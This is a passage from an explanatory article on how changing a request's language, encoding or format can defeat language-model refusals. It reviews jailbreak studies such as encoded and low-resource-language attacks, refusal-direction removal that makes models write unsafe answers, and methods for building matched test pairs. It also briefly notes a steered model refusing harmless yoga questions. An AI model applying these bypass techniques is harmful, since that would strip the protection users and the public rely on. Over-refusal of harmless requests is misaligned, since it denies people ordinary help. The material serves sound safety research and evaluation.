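# Locating failures of a model's safety behaviour by changing the language, encoding or medium of a request

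## What changing the form of a request can reveal

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, by learning to predict text from a vast collection of writing. In safety training, developers then use human or machine judgments of a model's replies to adjust it until it declines certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusals, the replies that decline a request, tend to be short and formulaic, and in English they often open with an apology or "I cannot".

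Whether a model refuses a request depends on the request's form as well as its content. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from spring 2023, what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, and it refused. When they put the same question in a standard computer encoding, which makes text look unreadable, the model answered. Translation can have the same effect. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba.

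The model's answer in the stop sign example was on topic, so it must have decoded the string and failed at a later step. It may have missed that the request was about vandalism, or it may have recognised this and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) point out in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that these two failures look identical from outside but call for different repairs. If a model has no usable signal of harm in some language, it needs to learn one, but if it has the signal and does not act on it, some recalibration with a few examples may be enough.

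An input translation ablation is a test for telling such failures apart. The researcher changes the form of a request (its language, encoding, format or medium), keeps its content, and compares the model's behaviour on the two versions. In experiments, "ablation" means removing something to find out what depended on it, and here the researcher removes the request's familiar form. From this comparison alone, researchers can conclude only that form matters. To find the step that failed, they also put harmless requests through the same change (the benign arm) and take measurements inside the model.

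### Why ability outruns safety training

Wei and colleagues also proposed an explanation, which they called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. For example, a large model learns to follow encoded instructions during pretraining, but the examples in its safety training are probably almost all ordinary prose. The model can then follow an encoded request that it hasn't learned to refuse. The same reasoning applies to ciphers, less common languages and unusual output formats.

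"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) distinguishes mismatched generalization, in which safety training doesn't cover a form of request that the model can still understand, from competing objectives, in which the user's instructions set helpfulness against refusal, for example by dictating how the reply must begin. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. The distinction matters for any test that changes a request's form, because an encoded request usually comes with instructions for handling it, and those instructions may weaken refusal by themselves. In the paper's experiments, encoding the input had more effect than asking for encoded output, but doing both had by far the largest effect.

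The models in those experiments are long out of date, but researchers still use the idea. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it with combinations of attacks that a model resists one at a time. Wei and colleagues also concluded from it that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger could widen the gap if safety training does not extend to new domains as well. All of this rests on an inference about what the companies' safety data left out, and it concerns training. Finding where the gap appears in the model's processing requires examining its internals.

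### From tokens to a reply

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models that researchers open up for this work. Each layer reads the running vector at a token position and adds something to it:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

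This running vector is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. The attention term comes from many attention heads working in parallel, each carrying information from some token positions to others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

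Chat software wraps the user's words in marker tokens. By the last marker, the model has processed the whole request and is about to produce the first token of its answer. Many studies of refusal take their measurements at this marker.

### Finding a direction, removing it and adding it

The numbers in the residual stream at a given layer and position are the model's activations. One can picture them as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space as a property that the point can have more or less of. The usual way to find a direction for refusal is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on harmful and on harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

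$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The unit vector $\hat r$ keeps the direction and discards the length. The projection $s = \hat r^{\top} x$ then measures how far an activation $x$ lies along it. Removing the direction, or directional ablation, means subtracting that projection from the activation:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

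Adding it means pushing the activation along the direction with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha \hat r$$

Either change, made while the model runs, is a form of steering.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used these operations to establish the refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every marker token after the instruction. Each difference was a candidate direction. They tested the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best produced it when added, with little other change in behaviour.

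Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and position lowered refusal rates, and the models wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer raised refusal rates on 100 harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, giving the reason that yoga could be dangerous. The loss of refusal did not come from general damage, since Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before a permanent version of the removal and 79.8 after it.

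The effect of removing one direction can depend heavily on what else is in the prompt. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction permanently removed gave harmful answers in 79.9% of cases without its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but in only 22.6% with it. What the direction represents is also uncertain. The harmful instructions were also the ones that the models refused, so the contrast mixes harm with refusal, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". Aziz and colleagues use nearly the same calculation and call the result a harmfulness direction.

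The name of a direction is therefore a poor guide to what it represents, and readers need to know which requests, layer and token position were used to compute it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, for example, Zhao, Huang and colleagues obtained different directions at the end of the user's words and at the end of the whole prompt. More than one direction can also control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them has much the same effect.

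The other shared instrument is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A linear probe for harm computes

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^{\top} x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples. If the probe succeeds on requests it has not seen, information that separates harmful from harmless requests is present at that layer. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information. A probe may also latch onto some accidental correlate of harm, which is why they recommend comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. A stricter check removes the probe's direction and watches the behaviour. If behaviour changes, the information mattered. If it does not, the question stays open, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

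### Five steps at which refusal can break

Refusing a harmful request can be divided into five steps: reading the input, understanding it, recognising harm, turning that recognition into a decision to refuse, and writing the refusal. Here, "recognising" harm means only that the model's activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests. The table shows what we would expect to see if only one step failed.

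| Step that fails | In the replies | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the input | Garbled or irrelevant text, or a complaint that the input is unreadable; harmless requests fare no better | Probes cannot recover the words of the request |
| Understanding it | The model repeats, translates or comments on the text instead of answering it; harmless requests also go wrong | The words are recoverable, but the activations do not come to resemble those for the plain version |
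| Recognising harm | Fluent, on-topic answers to harmful and harmless requests alike | Harmful and harmless requests overlap; a probe for harm does little better than chance |
| Deciding to refuse | On-topic harmful answers, sometimes with a warning attached | Harm is readable, but the projection on a refusal direction stays about as low as for harmless requests |
| Writing the refusal | A refusal that breaks off, or an answer that follows reasoning in favour of refusing | A refusal signal forms and then fades before the answer begins |

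A model that misunderstands a request can appear safe because it gives little harmful help. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

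Failures to recognise harm and failures to decide to refuse look alike in a model's replies, but evidence from inside models supports separating them. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of medical models, signs of concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading in 11 of 14 requests that it later refused, and in none of 20 harmless ones. Refusal language appeared reliably only once the model was writing. Six other requests raised the same concerns, but the model answered them. This pattern would be expected from a failed decision, though the numbers are small. In a more tightly controlled case from *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 strongly marked a prompt as harmful, yet whether the model refused still depended on a change at a single later layer.

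In *Minionese*, a benchmark that varies the linguistic form of requests while keeping their meaning constant, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) treat a model as refusing when the projection $\hat r^{\top} x$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. They compute $\hat r$ from English requests that the model refused and others that it answered. On this view, a change of form can defeat refusal upstream, by destroying the representation of harm, or downstream, by leaving that representation intact but the projection just short of $\tau$.

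Safety training seems to act mostly on the later steps. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models before and after post-training, the stage that includes safety training. Probes could already detect harm in the models before post-training, and did not systematically improve afterwards. In all 18 pairs, however, post-training increased the amount by which the MLPs raised the odds of refusal words over compliant ones for harmful requests. This effect also moved towards the end of the network, with the last quarter of the layers supplying a median of 23% of it before post-training and 64% after. If models learn to recognise harm largely in pretraining, that recognition may well survive a change of form that disrupts the later steps.

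Deciding and writing are the hardest two stages to separate. Weng and colleagues measure recognition and writing, but not the decision in between. The clearest sign of a late failure comes from models that reason at length before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some of these models, the score from a refusal probe stays high through the reasoning and drops sharply just before the answer.

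Reasoning models also show that the five steps are a working simplification. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that the decision whether to refuse can occur anywhere in the chain of reasoning, and finds that opening sentences with similar meanings can lead to opposite outcomes. Even in simpler models, the steps need not run in strict order, because many heads and layers contribute to each. Commercial services also screen inputs and outputs with separate filters, so a refusal may not come from the model.

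### Changing the input and changing the activations

Input translation ablation changes only the request and can be done through a chat window. Directional ablation changes the model's activations while it processes the same request, which requires access to the model's internals. If the model complies after directional ablation, its refusal depended on the direction that was ablated. This does not show that translated or encoded requests avoid refusal through the same mechanism.

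In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of test. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B the same questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both open and multiple-choice form. The models refused a substantial share of the open questions and almost none of the multiple-choice ones. They chose the correct letter about as often on questions they usually refused in open form as on the rest, so they could evidently still read and understand the questions they refused.

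The researchers computed a refusal direction from refused and answered prompts in another dataset. At layer 11 of Llama, questions that the model mostly refused in open form had a cosine similarity with that direction of 0.11 to 0.12. As multiple choice, the same questions scored 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts, as expected if no decision to refuse forms. Removing the direction from the multiple-choice runs left the model's choice of letter essentially unchanged, so the direction was not carrying the answer. The researchers then silenced the ten attention heads that did most to promote an answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Silencing random heads in the same layers had very little effect.

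Five per cent is still far from a refusal, and the results for Qwen were weaker throughout. The two versions were also less alike than they should have been. The multiple-choice form adds answer options, and the researchers counted refusals differently in each version. For open questions they looked for certain phrases in the full replies, and for multiple-choice questions they checked whether the most likely next token was a letter. When they broke the multiple-choice prompt into its parts, they found that the instruction to answer with a letter was decisive, and this instruction is easy to overlook when one means to change only the format.

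## Making two versions of the same request

Most changes of form, like the multiple-choice format, also change something else. Anyone building a pair of requests therefore has to choose a change that affects the step being tested, and then find out what else changed.

### Choosing the change

A model cannot recognise harm in words it has failed to read, so when a change disrupts an early step, researchers learn little about the later ones. To test whether a model recognises harm in another language, it makes sense to start with a language the model understands well. In a low-resource language, one with little text available for training, the model may not understand the request well enough to recognise harm in it.

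| Change of form | Steps it mainly tests | What tends to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request into a widely used language | Recognising harm, deciding to refuse | Phrasing, length, cultural meaning |
| Whole request into a low-resource language | Understanding, as well as the later steps | Translation quality, number of tokens |
| One part into another language | Recognising harm in that part | Amount of foreign text, naturalness |
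| Same language in another script | Reading | Familiar spelling |
| Encoding or cipher | Reading | Length, added instructions for decoding |
| Picture of the text | Reading from an image | Layout, accompanying text |
| Recording of the text | Reading from sound | Voice, accent, pace |

Applying several changes to the same requests narrows down the cause of a failure further. Ifebi and colleagues paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length. They then made three versions of each pair: a full translation, a translation of only the words that differ between the two requests, and the full translation written in another script. If a model refuses a harmful request in full translation but answers it when the same words are written in another script, the language itself did not cause the failure.

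Researchers can measure the effect of the instructions that accompany an encoding, picture or recording by putting the same instructions around ordinary text (the template arm). They also need harmless requests (the benign arm) to see whether the model has started refusing everything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compares four versions of each item: harmful plain, harmful encoded, harmless plain and harmless encoded.

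### What else changes in translation

Most translated pairs start from English collections of harmful requests. PolyRefuse, a dataset used to study refusal across languages, draws on three of them (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, 2026). Translation can make a harmful request harmless. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined MultiJail, a widely used set of 315 requests in ten languages. In its Bengali version, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming up a car. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable or serious problems in 11% of them.

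To see how much such errors matter, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial systems. It gives the probability that system $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the system's general safety and $\delta_{jL}$ is its adjustment for the language. $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the request in English, and $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the request separates safer systems from less safe ones. $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that the language adds to all requests, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the further difficulty specific to this request in this language.

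Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but the worst translations had a mean $\tau$ of 0.582, compared with 0.125 for good ones, and the hot-wiring question had the highest values in the dataset. Bad translations can therefore mislead anyone who studies individual requests. They may also contribute to the average gap between languages, because if all the translations into one language were somewhat poor, much of the effect would be attributed to $\gamma_L$ instead of to translation quality.

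A perfect translation can also change what a request means to its readers. Native speakers looked at 30 translations they had rated perfect but that had extreme values of $\tau$. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a request for someone's US Social Security number in a language whose speakers mostly have no such number. Five of the 12 requests came across differently, for example as less threatening or more formal.

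The style of machine translation may matter too. Ifebi and colleagues translated English requests into another language, back into English, and then into the other language again. Compared with a single translation, this raised the compliance rate for Korean from 14% to 51% in Aya Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model, and for Hindi from 15% to 48% in Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that the extra steps made the phrasing more natural and the harm harder to detect. But the steps could also have made the requests less harmful, which the compliance rates alone cannot rule out.

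### Checking that the content survived

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* provides a useful standard. It treats a translation as adequate if it keeps the requested action, target, constraints and level of detail, and adds no warning or refusal. A stricter second audit accepted a translation only if it fully preserved both the meaning and the harmful intent. On intent alone, 93.6% to 100% of the translations passed, depending on the language.

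The easiest check is back-translation, which means translating the new version back into the original language and comparing the result with the original. It can miss serious errors. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on manuals for farm machinery, reviews the evidence and notes that a wrong translation of "tit for tat" can come back as perfect English. Similarity scores work reasonably well for comparing whole translation systems but poorly for single sentences. In a study of 52 users, back-translation made people more confident in their translations but did not improve them. In a study with physicians, however, it caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than automatic quality scores did.

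*IndicDBBench* (2026) adds that round-trip scores depend mostly on how predictable the text is, and that text left in English by mistake gets a perfect score. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) found 274 items still in English, 1.2% of those they audited, although all had passed the format checks. Back-translation is therefore useful for flagging translations to recheck, but a good result is weak evidence that the content survived.

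Automatic quality scores, by contrast, can miss whether a harmful request is still harmful after translation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports a high average score of 0.866 out of 1 for its translations into five Indian languages, but notes that the score measures accuracy and fluency, not harmfulness, which it leaves to native speakers to judge.

Rating the intent of each version separately is a direct way to check whether translation changed it. Al Sahili and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, label 1,213 prompts as harmful or benign in English and in 11 other languages, seeing one version at a time. Of the prompts it judged harmful in English, it judged 6.7% benign after translation. Some of these changes must be the model's errors, since it agreed with the datasets' original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. Agreement was at most 3.5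 points lower on the translations, which roughly indicates how much translation itself changed the prompts. When the same model saw each translation next to its source, it rated 99.6% as faithful, but Al Sahili and colleagues consider such side-by-side ratings too lenient to replace human ones.

Human reviewers are slower and need clear instructions. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) had native speakers rate fluency, accuracy and the preservation of harmful intent separately, on 50 sentences per language. Separate ratings are useful because a fluent translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. *IndicSafe* (2026) told its translators not to soften harmful requests and to flag anything they could not translate. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), native speakers read all 440 prompts in each language and rewrote any that were inaccurate.

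That last project used Google Translate because language models had often refused to translate harmful prompts in early trials. Such refusals can bias a dataset, because if researchers drop the refused requests, the remaining ones will probably be milder.

### Literal and localised versions

A faithful translation may still be something that no speaker of the language would write. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which government AI institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages. They concluded that literal translation is not enough. For instance, English names left in the prompts turned them into mixed-language inputs. The alternative is to localise a request by adapting its wording, names and setting to the people who speak the language.

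Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, made both kinds of version in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected Google Translate output to produce the literal versions. Native speakers on the research team then rewrote these in more natural and culturally familiar terms, checked one another's work and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

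The researchers ran both versions through Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they took the difference in means between unsafe and safe English prompts as the refusal direction $r_{\text{en}}$, and computed a matching difference $r_{\ell}$ for each version in each language. They then measured how much of the English direction the other language reproduced:

$$\text{retained} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_{\text{en}}}$$

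Localising the prompts made little difference, and in these results it mattered far less than changing the language from English. At layer 16, the retained share for Twi in Qwen was 8.6% with literal prompts and 6.6% with localised ones. For Swahili in Llama, the only case above 10%, the figures were 27.3% and 27.7%. The average probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones.

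This conclusion is tentative. Many of the localised prompts differ from the literal ones by only a word or two. For example, two Swahili requests for help opening a fake bank account differ only in the word for "fake". The safe prompts also came from different datasets in different languages, so differences in topic or style may explain part of the distance from English. Even a small change in wording could alter a reply completely. When asked in literal Swahili for help finding a buyer for stolen goods, Mistral produced garbled remarks about Google Translate, but when given the localised version, it offered to find a buyer.

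In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated language from setting more cleanly by writing 670 harmful requests in four versions: English with American places and institutions, Korean with American ones, English with Korean ones, and Korean with Korean ones. Translators replaced each American reference with a comparable Korean one and translated the result back into English as a check. With all four versions, researchers can estimate the separate effects of language and setting and see whether they interact, which they couldn't do by comparing only the first and last.

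Across the models, the Korean-language versions drew less harmful content than the English ones, contrary to the usual finding that safety weakens outside English. Giving the request a Korean setting partly cancelled this reduction in some models. Many of the requests also used role-play or other persuasive devices. When Lee and colleagues removed these devices, the reduction shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. At least part of the apparent effect of Korean was therefore probably due to the devices working better in English. Other researchers have found that prompts adapted to Korea succeed more often than direct translations, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the models and on how researchers write the prompts.

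### Translating one part at a time

Whole-prompt translation cannot show which part of a request matters. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split each request into what the user asks for, such as "write a script", and the harmful content, such as "exploit vulnerabilities". They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish and kept all remaining words in English. This gives nine configurations, shown here with refusal rates for Mistral Small 4, as scored by the second of two judge models:

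| | Harmful content in English | Harmful content in Chinese | Harmful content in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in English | 88.9% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Request in Chinese | 81.6% | 75.8% | 74.7% |
| Request in Spanish | 88.4% | 79.5% | 77.9% |

The main comparison is between a prompt with only the request in Spanish and a prompt with only the harmful content in Spanish. Each contains one translated span, so both differ from the original in the same number of places. In an earlier pilot, any trailing qualifier took the language of the harmful content, so some pairs compared a prompt with two translated spans to a prompt with one. The gap in harmful answers between the two versions was 13.2 points on 53 requests with unequal span counts and zero on 38 with equal counts. The two groups contained different requests, and the result depended on how the researchers combined repeated answers,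 but it led them to keep all qualifiers in English.

The researchers drew 300 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Three language models marked the two parts of each request, and at least two of them agreed on both parts for 245 requests. Another model then checked whether each mixed version was readable and kept the original intent, and only 190 requests passed in all nine configurations.

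The losses were uneven. All 45 copyright requests dropped out, and only three of the 20 requests about chemical or biological harm remained, mostly because the checking model returned no verdict on the others. It also marked 24 copyright requests as having lost their intent in the all-English configuration, where the wording was unchanged. The results therefore cover only requests that divide neatly in two and pass an imperfect automatic filter.

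The table below gives the swap effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive number means the model refused more often when the request was in the foreign language and the harmful content was in English.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | +1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
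| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

The Gemini and DeepSeek results are the main analysis. Zhou and colleagues specified six tests in advance and used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several tests. With the first judge's labels, none of the four swaps had a statistically significant effect, although the three positive effects came close (p = 0.065, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The only significant result among the six tests was that DeepSeek's swap effect was larger in Spanish than in Chinese. With the second judge's labels, the effects of the two Spanish swaps were significant.

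The researchers added the other two models after seeing these results. Mistral's effect in Spanish was by far the clearest. It refused 28 requests only when the harmful content was in English, and two only when it was in Spanish. The effect remained significant after correction for all 12 tests on the four models, and the second judge's labels gave a similar effect of 12.1 points. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of requests in every configuration, which left little room for an effect.

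A model might refuse less because it has not understood the request. To check this, the researchers separately asked Gemini to recover both parts of every prompt, and it succeeded on 70.4% of them. Among requests that it understood in both versions, the swap effect was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, close to the original 5.3, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the effect in Gemini. The check is rough, because mixing languages affects which prompts the model understands, and so which requests remain in the comparison.

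The automatic refusal labels closely matched human labels. Two people read 185 responses without knowing the model, the configuration or the automatic labels, and they agreed about refusal on 183. After the researchers settled the few open cases, the first automatic judge matched the human refusal labels on 182 responses and the second on 183. The judges matched the human labels for whether a response gave useful harmful help on 178 and 177 responses, respectively. The audit did not cover the automatic intent check that had removed many requests.

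The design cannot separate the effect of which part is translated from the effect of how much text is translated. In the 190 requests, the Chinese translation of the harmful content averaged 14.3 characters, against 6.1 for the request. Back-translation also preserved the harmful content slightly less well than the request. Mistral may refuse less because it reacts less strongly to harmful words in Spanish, or because less of the prompt is in English. Matching the two parts for length would help distinguish these explanations. The benign arm had only 50 requests, too few to show whether the effect is specific to harmful content.

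### A checklist for a matched pair

1. Choose a change that leaves the earlier steps intact, and write down what else it is likely to alter.
2. Hold everything else constant, including names, qualifiers and instructions. Count the translated spans and measure how much text they contain.
3. Check that each new version asks for the same action, against the same target, with the same constraints and detail. Rate harmful intent separately from fluency, with native speakers where possible.
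4. Confirm that the text is really in the intended language or script.
5. Avoid a strict fluency threshold if the change itself makes text less fluent. Requiring three out of five for naturalness would have kept 95% of Zhou and colleagues' prompts in one single-language configuration and 44% in a mixed one.
6. Compare versions only on requests that survive in all of them, and report what dropped out, by topic.
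7. Test separately whether the model can recover the content of the new version.
8. Include the benign arm, and the template arm if the change needs instructions.
9. Allow for long replies and treat empty ones as missing. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 10% of one model's replies broke off in Zhou and colleagues' tests, and more often in some configurations than in others.
10. Use two judges from companies whose models are not under test, and have people check a sample without knowing which version they are reading.

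## Telling refusal, harmful help and confusion apart

Someone has to classify each of the two replies to a matched pair of requests. The compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, is easy to compute, but working instructions for a crime and a page of nonsense both count as compliance. A researcher needs at least five labels to find the step that failed.

| Label | What the reply does | Where the failure probably lies |
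|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines because the request is harmful | No failure |
| Safe answer | Stays on topic but gives only harmless information or legal alternatives | No failure |
| Harmful help | Gives usable help with the harmful aim, with or without a warning | Recognising harm, deciding or writing |
| Misread request | Answers a different question coherently | Understanding |
| Unusable reply | Repeats or translates the prompt, breaks down, or complains about the language | Reading or understanding |

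Refusals and safe answers can be hard to separate. In the joint test by government AI institutes, Vij and colleagues found that models prompted in Farsi or Cantonese often offered a legal alternative without saying that they would not help. Anyone who counts phrases like "I cannot" will miss these replies.

Replies that mix refusal with help also need a fixed grading rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a reply in which the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. The company's grading flagged many such replies for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Evaluators could defend a more lenient rule, but they would have to apply it in every language.

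Replies to the benign requests get the same labels, and those marked as misread or unusable show how much confusion the new form causes when no harm is involved. Recording the language of each reply also helps, since one model in the joint test answered half of its Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose a researcher puts 100 harmful requests to a model in English and in translation, with these invented results:

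| | Refusal in translation | Harmful help in translation | Misread in translation | Unusable in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in English | 52 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 90 |
| Harmful help in English | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 20 | 12 | 13 | 100 |

The compliance rate rises from 10% to 45% in the second language, but harmful help only doubles, from 10 requests to 20. In 12 other cases the model answered the wrong question, and in 13 it produced nothing usable. Someone who saw only the compliance rates might therefore overestimate how far safety training had failed in the second language. More safety training might help with the 20 harmful responses, but it would do little for the other 25.

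Since each request appears in both forms, the researcher can compare them one by one. A request with the same outcome in both forms says nothing about which form is safer. The evidence comes from the discordant pairs, in which the outcome differs. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that changed in one direction, $c$ the number that changed in the other, and $n$ the number of all pairs. The difference between the two rates is then $(b-c)/n$. If form made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test asks how often fair coins would give a split at least this uneven:

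$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

In the example, the model refused 38 requests only in English and 3 only in translation, which gives a $p$ of about one in a hundred million. It gave harmful help with 15 requests only in translation and 5 only in English, which gives a $p$ of 0.04. So there is overwhelming evidence that translation reduced refusals, but only modest evidence that it increased harmful help.

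Comparisons between languages have to report differences in both directions. The joint test's rater found 21 cases out of 496 where the reply was acceptable in English but not in Farsi. Without the number of cases that went the other way, readers can't tell whether this is a gap between the languages or ordinary variation. In Cantonese, the two kinds of case were about equally common.

A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so Zhang and colleagues collected ten replies to every request under each setting. A researcher should first average the ten replies for each request, because counting them as ten independent pairs will overstate the evidence.

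### Early studies of translated requests

Three early teams separated confusion from harm, all with labels modelled on those of Wei and colleagues. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages with Google Translate. They translated GPT-4's replies back into English, and human raters sorted them into on-topic engagement, refusal and unclear replies. These are the results for English and the four low-resource languages:

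| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

GPT-4 had a higher compliance rate in Hmong than in Zulu (95% against 83%), but it engaged harmfully nearly twice as often in Zulu. In some of the unclear replies, GPT-4 explained what a virus is instead of helping to release one, or took a request for a hacking "script" as a request for a play. In others, it only named the language or translated the prompt. Yong and colleagues did not establish how much of this confusion came from faulty translation of the requests and how much from GPT-4's weakness in the languages.

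The paper's headline success rate of 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the four low-resource languages. That is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it is far above the rate in any one language.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, created MultiJail by having people translate English requests into nine languages. They labelled replies safe, unsafe or invalid. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. These rates are much lower than Yong and colleagues' results, probably mostly because the two teams chose different languages. Both tested the same version of GPT-4, and their results were close in some shared languages, at 12.7% and 13.3% in Bengali and 3.5% and 3.7% in Arabic.

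The "safe" label covered both refusals and harmless answers, so these labels can't give a refusal rate. They can still show when a low unsafe rate is suspect. Llama 2's chat model gave unsafe replies to only 1.3% of the Bengali requests, but 40.6% of its replies were invalid. Deng and colleagues note that its apparent safety may simply reflect these invalid replies.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, made the separation explicit with two measures:

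$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful}+\text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{following rate} = 1-\frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all}}$$

GPT-4 was both less safe and more confused in low-resource languages. Its harmful rate was 25% to 38% in nine low-resource languages, compared with 0% to 2% in nine high-resource ones. Its instruction-following rate was 65% to 82%, compared with 98% to 100%.

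The team also compared Llama 2 7B before and after Meta's chat training. Before chat training, the model's rates of harmful responses were similar, at 77.4% in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. Afterwards they were 35.6% and 57.0%. On this measure, the gap widened largely because the training reduced harmful responses less in low-resource languages.

### The gap in recent models

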